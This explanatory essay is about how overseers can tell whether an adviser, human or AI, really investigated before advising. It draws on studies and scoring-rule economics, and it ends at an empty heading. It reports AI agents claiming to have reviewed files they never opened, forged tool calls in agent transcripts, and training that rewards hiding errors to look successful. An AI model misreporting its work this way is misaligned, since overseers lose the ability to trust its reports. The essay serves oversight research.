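# Checking whether AI systems and human evaluators investigated before they advised

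## What an overseer has to check before relying on advice

People who receive advice usually haven't seen the work behind it. Suppose a manager asks an adviser to read the 200 files of code in a new version of the company's payments service and say whether it can be released. The adviser could be a human engineer or an AI agent, meaning a language model that opens files, runs commands and searches on its own. The adviser replies, "Yes, all files reviewed." Writing that reply takes about a second, whether the adviser read all 200 files, 20 or none.

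The manager is the overseer, the reading and testing is the investigation, and the sentence she gets back is the report. The report takes almost no work to write compared with the investigation. The manager could read all 200 files herself, but that would make the adviser unnecessary.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the 221 files of a payments service, about 11,500 lines, and asked for a one-page decision on whether to ship it. They had planted four defects in the code. One was in a batch endpoint, which accepts many requests at once. It checked permission for the first account in the batch and accepted the others without checking. Across this and four similar tasks, agents often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened.

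### Four things an overseer can examine

The manager can wait and see what happens after the release. This outcome is the only evidence that doesn't come from the adviser or another reviewer, but it comes late. A thief may take a year to find the hole in the batch endpoint, and if the adviser says "no" and the company holds the release back, nobody learns whether the service would have been fine. Even a clear outcome shows only whether the advice was right, not whether anyone read the files.

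For that she needs a log of what the adviser did and saw. With an AI agent, the surrounding software can save every tool call (each command the agent issues) and every result, and a short script can compare the 200 file names with that log. A human engineer leaves a less complete record, perhaps some access logs and notes. The record can show that the text of a file reached the adviser, but not whether the adviser understood or used it. The record is also worthless if the adviser can write to it, and this is a practical worry. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of forged tool calls.

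Many language models also write a chain of thought before they answer, and the manager could read that. She might find a line such as "this folder looks like old tests, skip it", which explains a gap that the log only shows. But the adviser wrote this text too, and it may leave out whatever drove the answer. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is a looser standard, which requires only that a reader can use the reasoning to predict or detect the behaviour she cares about.

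Last, the overseer can test the conclusion herself. If she succeeds, she learns whether it is right, which is what she wanted in the first place. The difficulty depends a great deal on the conclusion. If the answer is "No, the batch endpoint lets through accounts without permission", she knows where in the code to look, but a "Yes" to the same question gives her no particular place to start.

### Why a right answer is no proof of investigation

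Both careful and careless work can lead to right or wrong advice. In a hypothetical set of 100 releases, 90 are sound and 10 have a serious defect. One adviser reads everything, catches eight of the ten defective releases, and never raises a false alarm. The other reads nothing and approves every release.

| Adviser | 90 sound releases | 10 defective releases |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | "yes" 90 times | "no" 8 times, "yes" twice |
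| Reads nothing | "yes" 90 times | "yes" 10 times |

The careless adviser is right 90% of the time, which would look like good performance. But both advisers approve releases that turn out fine equally often, so one such approval gives the manager no reason to think that the adviser opened a file. If the careful adviser sometimes blocked a sound release by mistake, as real reviewers do, a correct "yes" would even be slight evidence against careful work. The two advisers differ only on defective releases, where the careless one approves five times as many as the careful one and never says "no" while pointing to the faulty line.

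The two defective releases that the careful adviser approved also matter, because an agent can have the evidence and still not report the problem. Smyth and colleagues found that when every line needed to identify a planted defect had reached the agent, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. To see how agents miss such defects, they gave a model only the defective file from a task about mathematical proofs and asked for the usual sign-off. The runs that approved the proof restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and said that every step was justified, when the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a standard argument and did not check the one on the page, but they offer this only as an interpretation.

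### When checking costs less than doing

An overseer can often check a piece of work without redoing it. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished one by looking over its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and hands over the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second.

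Proofs in a formal language are similar. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in a language with exact rules, a program can confirm that each step follows. But this guarantees only the statement that was proved. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that someone still has to show that the proof's model of the world matches reality. A payments program could provably meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification omits the rule that every account in a batch needs permission.

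Other work has no such shortcut, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking that someone else's data-processing code works can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in a moment but takes years to test.

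How hard it is to check an answer to the manager's question depends on the answer. Someone who says "There is a defect" can point to the place in the code. "There is no defect here" is a claim about every line and about how the lines interact across files, so there is nothing to point to, and confirming it may require repeating the whole search. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in a wide range of fields. Bugs are his main example: once somebody has found a bug and shown it to you, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. He grants that the helper who points out bugs may not find them all.

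Everyday experience may make checking look easier than it is, because nobody expects it to be complete. Reviewers of scientific papers miss errors and auditors miss fraud, and we still say that they can do their jobs. But delegating work may not require catching everything. A decent chance of catching bad work, plus the right to send back anything unclear, might be enough. I think whether it is enough depends on what is being checked.

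A decent chance of catching a problem may be enough to check whether the adviser did the reading, but it gives little assurance that the payments service is safe, since a thief needs only one security hole.

Preparation can also make checking easier. Wei's examples are the answer key to a maths competition and a good set of tests for a program. A test that sends a batch with two accounts, one of them without permission, would expose the planted defect in seconds and could be rerun on every later release, but somebody has to think of it first. The report in the example made two claims, "yes" and "all files reviewed". An overseer who lacks the resources to check the "yes" can often still check the record to see whether all the files were reviewed.

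### How training can reward the look of finished work

Earlier checks have already shaped how an AI adviser behaves. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. For some tasks, a program supplies the score instead, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote.

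Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the human rater sees only part of the work. They start from a standard model of how raters choose between two runs, A and B:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

G is the true worth of a run, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better of two runs. If the rater sees everything, enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which is all training needs. A rater who sees only the report responds to her expectation of G given that report, so training pushes the model towards runs that look good to her.

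Two runs might both end in "Yes, all files reviewed", one after reading 200 files and the other after reading 20. Because the reports are identical, the formula gives each a one-half probability of being preferred, so reading the extra 180 files did not improve the first run's chances. Suppose a third run accurately reports that it read only 20 files. If the rater values an apparently complete review two points above an admittedly partial one, and β equals 1, she will prefer the false report to the honest one about 88% of the time.

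In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent tries to install software, fails, and hides the error messages. The rater sees a clean log and prefers it to one that shows the error. Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where the same run always looks the same to the rater. If training on her ratings produces behaviour that falls short of the true best, that behaviour involves "deceptive inflation" (appearing to perform better than it does), "overjustification" (sacrificing real performance to make a good impression), or both. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly could correct for this, but they call that case unrealistic.

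It is less clear whether this is why agents claim reviews they did not do. Smyth and colleagues consider two possible explanations but test neither. Graders may have given good marks to convincing summaries. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. In that case, the difference would appear only on long, tedious jobs. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

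Showing the grader the log would help with the first problem, but the form of the score matters too. A grader can read the entire log and still give the whole run a single score, which can easily obscure the fact that a file was skipped.

### Scalable oversight and the two uses of checking

Researchers discuss much of this under the name scalable oversight, which refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer correctly judge the work of a more capable system. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on goals that are too expensive for people to evaluate often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified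 oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean oversight of a large number of outputs (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*).

The 200 files are mainly a problem of volume, because a competent engineer could understand any one of them but doesn't have time to read them all. If the service relied on cryptography that nobody at the company understood, the problem would be difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human overseers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They also report no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

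Most proposals add more AI, such as a critic that looks for faults or a debate between two systems. The helper then needs checking too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap. Still, an unreliable helper can be useful. Bowman and colleagues let people question a chatbot that often made mistakes while they answered hard multiple-choice questions. The people did about 10 percentage points better than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points better than they had done without it. But the study had only eight participants, and its questions, unlike the manager's, had known answers.

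An overseer may want a check for either of two purposes. One is to decide whether to rely on a particular piece of advice. The manager needs the result before the release, so an outcome she learns next year comes too late. She can spend more on the check when more money is at stake, and she can refuse to go ahead if she is still unsure. If she rereads 10 of the 200 files and finds no problems, any problems in the other 190 remain uncorrected.

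The other purpose of checking is to produce the reward a model learns from. A developer scores a great many runs in training, so each check has to be quick and easy. Wei even claims that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how easily its results can be verified. An outcome that arrives too late for one release can still be useful, because it can shape how the model handles the next. A check of 10 files can also be useful if the model cannot predict which 10 and loses enough reward for skipping one of them. But consistently overlooking the same thing does more damage in training than in a single decision. A manager who never looks at the batch endpoint may approve one bad release, while a grader with the same habit repeatedly teaches the model that it does not need to read that endpoint.

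## Paying for investigation that nobody can see

The manager with the 200 files could also change how she pays the adviser instead of watching the work. If the adviser's pay depends on how the release turns out, and she sets the amounts well, even an adviser who cares only about money will read the files. Economists have studied versions of this scheme since the 1980s. It requires a known outcome, so assume for now that everybody eventually learns whether the release was sound, even if the manager held it back.

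### How the model works

Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, describe a problem that runs roughly like this:

1. The release is either sound or defective. Nobody knows which, but both sides agree on a prior, the probability that it is sound before anyone looks.
2. The manager announces what she will pay for each combination of report and outcome.
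3. The adviser privately decides whether to investigate, and bears the cost.
4. An adviser who investigates sees a signal, meaning evidence that moves the probability up or down. One who doesn't still has only the prior.
5. The adviser reports.
6. The truth about the release comes out and the manager pays.

The manager never sees whether the adviser investigated or what the adviser found. Papireddygari and Waggoner also impose limited liability, which means the adviser may earn nothing but never owes the manager money.

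Write q for the adviser's probability that the release is sound, and U(q) for the most an adviser with that belief can expect to earn by choosing the best report. Investigating pays when

average of U(q) after investigating − U(prior) ≥ cost

The left side is the amount by which evidence raises the adviser's expected pay. The manager has to make it large enough without overspending.

The adviser can report a probability instead of a yes or no, but then she also needs the adviser to state it honestly. A scoring rule is a formula that sets pay from the stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if an adviser who believes the probability is q can't expect to earn more by stating a different one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the standard example, the quadratic rule, which pays 100 × [1 − (r − x)²] for a stated probability r, where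 x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.75 expects to earn 81.25 by stating it, while stating 0.5 pays 75 whether or not the event happens.

An adviser can still report honestly without investigating, though. Suppose the release is sound with probability 0.95, and a full investigation costs the adviser 5 and reveals the truth. Under the quadratic rule, an adviser who reads nothing and honestly reports 0.95 expects a payment of 95.25, while one who investigates is certain to get 100. The gain of 4.75 is less than the cost, so the adviser doesn't investigate, and the manager pays about 95 for a number she already had. Liu and Saona make the general point that a proper rule can still pay too little for the research, and that proper rules differ a lot in how much they reward it.

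### Why a rare warning has to be expensive

When the adviser again reports only "approve" or "reject", the manager can pay the same amount w for any correct verdict. An adviser who approves without reading is right 95% of the time and expects 0.95w. An adviser who investigates gets w but spends 5 investigating. Investigating is worth it only if w − 5 is at least 0.95w, so w must be at least 100. The manager therefore has to pay at least 100 each time for work that costs the adviser 5.

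She can do much better by paying different amounts for the two verdicts. Call the pay for a correct approval a and the pay for a correct rejection r, with nothing for a wrong verdict. An adviser who investigates expects 0.95a + 0.05r − 5. That has to match two lazy strategies:

- Approving blindly brings 0.95a, so 0.05r must be at least 5, and r must be at least 100.
- Rejecting blindly brings 0.05r, so 0.95a must be at least 5, and a must be at least 5.26.

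| | 100 for any correct verdict | 5.26 for a correct "approve", 100 for a correct "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser approves without reading | 95 | 5 |
| Adviser rejects without reading | 5 | 5 |
| Adviser investigates, after the cost of 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Manager's expected payment for an investigated verdict | 100 | 10 |

These are minimum amounts, which leave the adviser indifferent between investigating and not, so a slightly higher payment would make investigating the better choice. Papireddygari and Waggoner prove that this type of rule is the cheapest when payments can't be negative. Each correct verdict earns a payment inversely proportional to how likely that verdict was to be right beforehand, and all the payments are then scaled up until they cover the cost of investigating.

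Under the cheaper rule, the graph of expected pay, U(q), is a lopsided V with its lowest point at the prior of 0.95. Expected pay falls from 100 when the adviser is sure of a defect to 5 at the prior, then rises slightly to 5.26 when the adviser is sure the release is sound. An adviser who hasn't looked is at the lowest point, so evidence in either direction raises their expected pay. With equal pay, the lowest point is at 0.5, and an adviser who hasn't looked can already expect 95 by relying on the prior.

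*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) caps the largest payment and looks for the rule that gives the adviser the biggest gain from investigating. The best rule has the same V shape, with its kink at the prior, and the designer needs to know only the prior to build it. In the release example, the paper's formula gives a maximum gain of 5 with a cap of 100. If company policy capped the payment at 50, no rule could give the adviser enough reason to investigate.

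A correct rejection has to pay so much because defects are rare. Reading changes a blind approver's answer only when the release is defective, so the payment for catching a defect has to cover the reading done on sound releases too. If only 1% of releases were defective, a correct rejection would have to pay 500. The manager's expected payment would still be 10, since she would rarely pay the 500, but equal pay for correct approvals and correct rejections would now cost her 500 every time. If a full investigation caught only eight defects in ten, as with the careful adviser in the earlier example, a correct rejection at the 5% rate would have to pay 125 instead of 100.

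The calculation depends heavily on both sides agreeing about the prior probability of a defect. An adviser who knows that this team's releases are defective only 2% of the time expects to gain only 2 from reading, so will skip it.

### Weak evidence and partial work

Some evidence is too weak to change a verdict. Suppose a quick scan raises an alarm on one release in ten, and 40% of those releases are defective. Under equal pay, an adviser who hears the alarm still earns more on average by approving, because the release is probably fine. The scan never changes the report, so no value of w makes it worth running. With the kink at the prior, an adviser who hears the same alarm can expect 40 from rejecting and about 3 from approving, and the scan raises the adviser's overall expected pay from 5 to 8.68.

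The scan is useful to the manager only if a 40% chance of a defect would make her hold the release. If she would ship anyway, it can't change her decision, so she shouldn't buy it at any price.

How much a poor rule wastes also depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the prior is even, investigating moves the probability only to 0.55 or 0.45, and payments are capped at 100. The adviser gains 5 by investigating under the V-shaped rule and 0.25 under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues show that the ratio between these gains grows without limit as the evidence gets weaker. They defend the quadratic rule only when the designer doesn't know the prior, because no single rule can then beat its worst-case performance by more than a constant factor.

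The scan also exposes a weakness in the basic model, which treats effort as all or nothing. If the scan costs 1, an adviser paid 5.26 and 100 prefers it to the full investigation, because it leaves the adviser with 7.68 instead of 5. The cheapest way to make the full investigation worthwhile again is to raise the payment for a correct rejection from 100 to about 368, which increases the expected payment from 10 to 23.4. A manager who doesn't know about the scan will set the payment too low, and the adviser will scan instead of investigating fully.

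In *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, Wu (2026) models an adviser who estimates a quantity, such as the profitability of a new market, and can choose any level of precision. The manager has a fixed budget and no other use for the money. For many common error distributions, including the bell curve, the best contract pays the whole budget if the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. This holds regardless of how much it costs the adviser to be precise.

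A review usually covers many questions, and Li and colleagues show that averaging the scores on all of them can badly weaken the incentive to investigate. Suppose a review covers 20 yes-or-no questions with even odds, and a thorough reading has a 1/20 chance of settling each one. If the scores are averaged, the reading raises expected pay from 50% of the maximum to 52.5%. If the adviser can instead choose, after reading, the one question that counts, the reading raises expected pay to about 82%. Li and colleagues encountered the problem while grading students' reviews of each other's work. An adviser who can work on one question at a time might stop after settling one. For that case, Li and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the adviser has to get several answers right.

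### When the adviser learns over time

An adviser who has tested for two days and found nothing is more confident in the release and has less reason to keep testing. Suppose each day of testing costs 1 and has an even chance of exposing a defect if one exists. On the first day, the chance of finding a defect is 2.5%, so a reward of 40 for a correct rejection covers the cost. On the third day, after two clean days, the chance is 0.65%, and the reward must be 154. The smallest matching reward for a correct approval is about 4.1. Together, these rewards put the kink near 0.974, between the prior of 0.95 and what the adviser believes after several clean days.

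Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study this problem in general. One of their examples is an analyst looking for red flags in a company's accounts. They find that the best rule need not give its strongest incentive at the prior, because it also has to keep the analyst working as beliefs change. It may include options that give some reward for a wrong prediction.

If the reward rises over time, the analyst can do nothing, wait, and claim to have learned something later. Li and Libgober show that one report at the end is enough if a red flag settles the question or if only one kind of flag can turn up. If flags are inconclusive and can point either way, the manager may need to change the options offered during the work.

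### Risk and reputation

So far the adviser has cared only about average earnings, but an adviser may also dislike risk. With payments of 5.26 and 100, investigating earns 0.26 nineteen times out of twenty and 95 once, after the cost of reading. Approving blindly earns 5.26 nineteen times out of twenty and nothing once. The averages are equal, but most people would approve blindly.

Risk aversion also affects honesty. Under the quadratic rule, a sufficiently cautious adviser who believes 0.75 will say 0.5 and take the certain 75. Liu and Saona show that with two possible outcomes, and leaving aside rules that ignore the report, essentially one rule keeps advisers honest at every degree of risk aversion. It pays a fixed higher sum if the outcome the adviser called more likely happens, and a fixed lower sum if it doesn't. This is equal pay for any correct verdict, the version that costs the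 manager 100. If she knows how risk-averse the adviser is, she can do better with a rule that still changes at the prior but pays different amounts.

An analyst can be rewarded with reputation instead of pay. In Li and Libgober's model, the reward can be an endorsement that helps the analyst's career, granted or refused depending on the prediction and what happened. But advisers also worry about effects on their reputation that no manager designed. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) start from the fact that everyone can see a project fail, but not the value of a project the adviser never proposed. An adviser who wants to look competent therefore turns down some risky projects that the organisation would have wanted.

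Their remedy is to pay the adviser after a failure. Suppose an adviser who is 60% sure of a project needs another 6 in expected pay before recommending it. A bonus of 10 after a success would provide that, and so would a payment of 15 after a failure. But more confident advisers, who would have recommended their projects anyway, would also be eligible for either payment. If 80% of recommended projects succeed, the success bonus costs an average of 8 per recommendation and the failure payment costs 3. The failure payment could also be a promise not to dismiss someone over a project that was reasonable when they proposed it.

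Lukyanov and colleagues leave hidden effort out of their model. In the release example, their remedy would make laziness more attractive, because a payment after a wrong approval goes to an adviser who approved without reading and never to one whose full investigation found the defect. To cancel this effect, the manager would have to raise the payment for a correct rejection by the same amount. So an organisation whose advisers are both timid and lazy can't fix the two problems separately.

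Career worries can also stop experts from advising at all. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Endogenous Vindication* (2025), a client carries out the project that an expert certifies. If working hard becomes easier for the client, a failure is harder to blame on poor execution and reflects more on the expert. For some combinations of preferences and costs, the expert then stops certifying anything. Lukyanov and Vlasova don't claim that this is usual.

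### Due diligence and the purchase of evidence

Private investment firms have nearly the same problem as the manager. A junior employee examines a company and recommends investing or passing, and the partners can't see how hard the employee looked. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) models this case, assuming that greater accuracy takes more effort, and works out which contract leaves the firm the most profit. Paying only for good investments would lead the employee to recommend everything, so the contract has to reward both "invest" followed by a high return and "pass" followed by a low one. To maximize its profit, the firm never needs more than three levels of pay, one of them zero.

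In symmetric cases a single bonus is enough, paid only when the return is extreme and matches the recommendation. In one of Keppo and Li's examples, a company returns 0, 1 or 2 times the money. Good companies return 2 three times as often as bad ones, but both return 1 equally often, so a bonus after a return of 1 would give the employee no reason to investigate. Keppo and Li also find that the firm may choose less accuracy than it could get, because accurate employees earn more bonuses. They assume that the firm later sees how the companies it turned down performed, for instance because a competitor invested in them.

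Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, considers a buyer who can ask an expert for proof. One example is a firm deciding whether to include a task in a test of AI systems. The expert starts with a private hunch, chooses which answer to look for and how hard, and may find evidence that settles the matter. She can hide this evidence but can't fake it. The buyer does best to pay only for evidence, at a price that doesn't depend on the hunch she reported. When searching takes little effort, he offers the same reward for proof of either answer. When it takes a lot, he rewards proof of only one, even if both matter equally to him. He pays for some useless evidence, because an expert who is already nearly sure may prove something that wouldn't have changed his decision.

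In the release example, proof halves the manager's expected payment from 10 to 5, exactly what the work costs, even though an adviser can prove only a defect and not its absence. If the manager pays 100 for a demonstrated defect and nothing for anything else, blind rejection earns nothing, so she no longer needs the 5.26 payment that discouraged it. But the adviser then does 19 investigations out of 20 for no pay, which a risk-averse person may refuse.

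### What carries over to a trained AI system

None of these economists model the training of an AI system, so applying their results to it is an inference, but the basic condition seems to carry over. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so for a model to learn to read the files, reading has to raise the expected score for its verdict by more than it lowers the score in other ways. Reading could lower the score through a penalty for long outputs or a higher chance of running out of time. If a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, reading the files in the release example raises the expected score by 0.05. With a length penalty of 0.06 for that reading, the model would learn to approve without opening any files.

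Limited liability does not carry over to training AI systems, because a developer can give a score of −95 as easily as a score of 5. Paying 5 for a correct verdict and fining 95 for a wrong one gives the adviser the same incentive as paying 100 and 0. Few people would sign a contract with that fine, but a developer doesn't need a model's agreement. Scores also cost nothing to issue, so the difference between expected payments of 100 and 10 hardly matters in training. The position of the kink still matters, because it determines whether weak evidence changes the score. Risk aversion may also matter less, since standard training aims to maximize the average score.

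AI systems have no direct equivalent to the human adviser's outside option of turning the job down, but a developer can create something like it by scoring "I did not finish the review" at zero and a wrong verdict far below zero. Admitting that the review is unfinished then has a higher expected score than guessing.

Unlike the manager, the developer can also set the prior. If half the releases in training are defective, equal pay of 10 is enough to cover a reading cost of 5, whereas the manager needed 100. But a model trained that way may learn to expect that defect rate and reject too many sound releases when reviewing real code.

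## Judging advisers when outcomes are late, noisy or never seen

So far the manager has always eventually learned whether the release was sound. In practice she may not find out for years, and if she holds the release back, she never will. A release may also fail because of a flaw that even a careful reviewer would have missed. For some advice, such as whether a research paper is good, experts with all the facts still disagree about what counts as success.

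### Different ways of being hard to verify

People often call all of these "hard-to-verify tasks". Nardo (2026), in *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, objects that sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify is like sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks which are only expensive to verify deserve their own category, because AI systems will probably take them over much sooner than the rest. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about testing AI systems on realistic tasks, calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to tell whether anyone achieved the goal. According to Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a task suits AI training if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds and can run on many solutions at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank.

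These distinctions matter because each difficulty has a different remedy:

| Advice | Trouble with the outcome | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact-check of a long essay | Checking every claim takes days | More money |
| A forecast of a product's profits in ten years | It comes too late | Waiting, or an early sign such as first-year sales |
| "Approve", for a release with a 2% chance of failing | One result says almost nothing | Many similar cases |
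| "Reject", for any release | Nobody sees it | Running some rejected releases anyway |
| A verdict on a research paper | Experts disagree about success | An agreed standard, if one exists |

The manager's payments service has several of these problems at once, which makes them harder to deal with. Many similar cases would average out the luck, but if each takes a year to resolve, she has to wait for all of them.

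### How many cases it takes to see past luck

Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The number of resolved cases the manager needs from each adviser to tell them apart is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two rates. The 7.84 comes from two conventional standards: a 5% chance of seeing a difference between equally good advisers, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.8 and 0.7 the formula gives about 290 cases each. To tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%, she needs about 1,140 each. At one release a week, that is 22 years of work per adviser.

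An AI adviser could review 1,140 old releases in about a day, which solves the problem if somebody knows how those releases turned out. For new releases, the wait for outcomes is as long as with a human adviser, and the developer may well replace the model before the outcomes are known.

She can learn faster by counting only the defective releases. The careful adviser in the earlier example catches eight out of ten of them and would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, while an adviser who reads nothing misses every one. If a tenth of releases are defective, about 30 releases will include three defective ones, but she can count them only after all three defects are discovered.

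This record doesn't show whether rejected releases would have failed. In the earlier set of 100 releases, two of the careful adviser's approvals fail and ten of the careless one's. A third adviser who rejects anything slightly unusual might block all ten defective releases and half of the 90 sound ones. That adviser would have the best record of the three, with 45 approvals and no failures, because the record leaves out the 45 sound releases that were rejected. The manager could run a random sample of rejected releases on a test copy of the service with no real money in it. This would reveal some false alarms, but it wouldn't show which releases thieves would have exploited, because they have no reason to attack a test copy.

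Advice can also change the outcome it was about. If an adviser rejects a release and the team then rewrites the faulty endpoint, the new version's success doesn't show that the rejection was a mistake.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know that luck played a part. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) report five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's decisions and the results. In one case, a doctor operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that the operation kills 8% of patients. The man survives in one version and dies in another.

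The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing new about the quality of the decision from its result. After a good result, they still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. In the cases that were gambles for money, they also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option had turned out badly. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

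For an overseer who can't see the work, however, a bad outcome is real evidence about the adviser. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that she hired the careful adviser or the careless one, and an approved release turns out to be defective. The careless adviser makes this mistake five times as often, so the chance that she hired the careless one rises from 50% to 83%. If she also has a reliable record that the adviser read every file, the failure should change her view much less. Outcome bias would lead her to blame the adviser anyway, and over time advisers learn to avoid such blame, for instance by rejecting too many releases.

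### Paying on an early sign

When the truth comes too late, the manager can base pay on an earlier signal related to it. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a firm that hires a consultant to predict a new product's long-term profits. The firm can't postpone the consultant's pay for years, but it soon has data on sales and customer satisfaction. When there are two possible states and the signal has two possible results, the cheapest contract pays only if the consultant's report and the signal agree.

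In the release example, suppose the manager hires outsiders to spend a month attacking a test copy of each release. They raise an alarm on 80% of the defective releases and 10% of the sound ones. As before, 5% of releases are defective and a full investigation costs the adviser 5.

| What the manager can observe | Pay for a matching "approve" | Pay for a matching "reject" | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
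| The truth | 5.26 | 100 | 10 |
| Alarms on 80% of defective and 10% of sound releases | 20 | 130 | 23 |
| Alarms on 60% of defective and 30% of sound releases | 111 | 240 | 81 |

Xia proves that in a two-state problem like this one, paying an adviser based on any signal that is even slightly more likely in one state than in the other can motivate any investigation that paying based on the truth could. But the payments needed can rise without limit as the signal gets noisier.

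Xia also works out which signals are cheapest to use. In his numerical example, adapted to the new product, strong early sales might follow 70% of products that will be profitable and 30% of those that won't. Good customer reviews might follow 50% and 20%. Good reviews are slightly stronger evidence of future profit than strong sales, but weak sales are much stronger evidence against it than poor reviews. In this example, basing the consultant's pay on sales costs the firm less, whatever it wants the consultant to find out, because strong and weak sales differ more in what they imply about future profit than good and poor reviews do.

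All this assumes that the adviser's evidence and the signal's errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. The assumption can easily fail. For example, an adviser who knows that the outside attackers only try the login page will read its code and skip the batch endpoint.

### Letting later forecasts grade earlier ones

Early signs matter for training too. If developers grade a three-month forecast on the day the model makes it, the model learns to write forecasts that look good that day. *Recursive forecasting*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a remedy for AI systems that care only about rewards they can collect soon after answering. For example, the overseer asks the model each month to predict what it will forecast the next month, then uses the next month's forecast to set the reward. For the last forecast, the overseer uses the real outcome instead.

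The scheme works backwards from the end. In December the model does best by forecasting the outcome as well as it can. In November it does best by forecasting December's answer, and since it has no reason to expect December's evidence to raise or lower its estimate, its best forecast is its current estimate of the outcome. The same reasoning applies back to January, but errors also pass back this way. If the model always forecasts 5% in June out of carelessness, it does best in May by forecasting 5% too.

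The restriction to short-sighted models matters because a model that maximized its total reward over the year could forecast 5% every month without looking at any evidence. Eleven of its twelve forecasts would get perfect scores, and only the last would be scored against the outcome. The method also needs an eventual outcome, so it doesn't work for a release that never ships.

An overseer might instead judge long-range advisers by their short-range forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which discusses forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, considers the objection that accuracy quickly falls to chance over long ranges. It replies that forecasters who keep updating over short ranges can still guide smaller policy changes in time, and that past tournaments suggest they will be more useful than people with a long view. This helps an overseer who has a series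 of smaller decisions to make, but it helps less with a single choice that she can't revise, because that choice depends on the long-range forecast itself.

### Known answers and consistent answers

The manager could also mix in old releases whose outcomes she already knows. If a tenth of the releases are old and the adviser can't tell which, she can pay only for verdicts on those and multiply the payments by ten. She then pays 1,000 for correctly rejecting an old release and nothing for correctly rejecting a new one. The adviser's expected pay and incentive to read stay the same.

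The test works only if the adviser doesn't recognise the old releases. Dates in the files could give them away, and a language model may have read about a well-known breach during training. An adviser who can spot the old releases can read only those carefully, approve everything else unread, and still get an excellent score. Even if the old releases are well disguised, the manager knows about their defects only because somebody found them, so a good score shows only that the adviser can find the sort of defect that people find.

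A manager can check whether an adviser's answers are consistent without knowing any outcome. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a breach within one year at 30% and, asked separately, the chance within two years at 20%. A breach within one year is also a breach within two, so the second figure can't be lower than the first. At least one of the answers must be wrong by five percentage points or more. With an AI adviser, she can put the two questions to separate copies, so neither can adjust its answer to match the other's.

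Passing a consistency test proves very little, because an adviser can be consistent and wrong. An adviser that opens no files and reports a 5% chance of a defect for every release will never contradict itself. Investigation can even make inconsistency more likely, since two copies of an adviser that read different files may reach different estimates. A contradiction is therefore a reason to look more closely, but rewarding consistency in training could teach a model to repeat a safe estimate without investigating.

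### Agreement with other advisers

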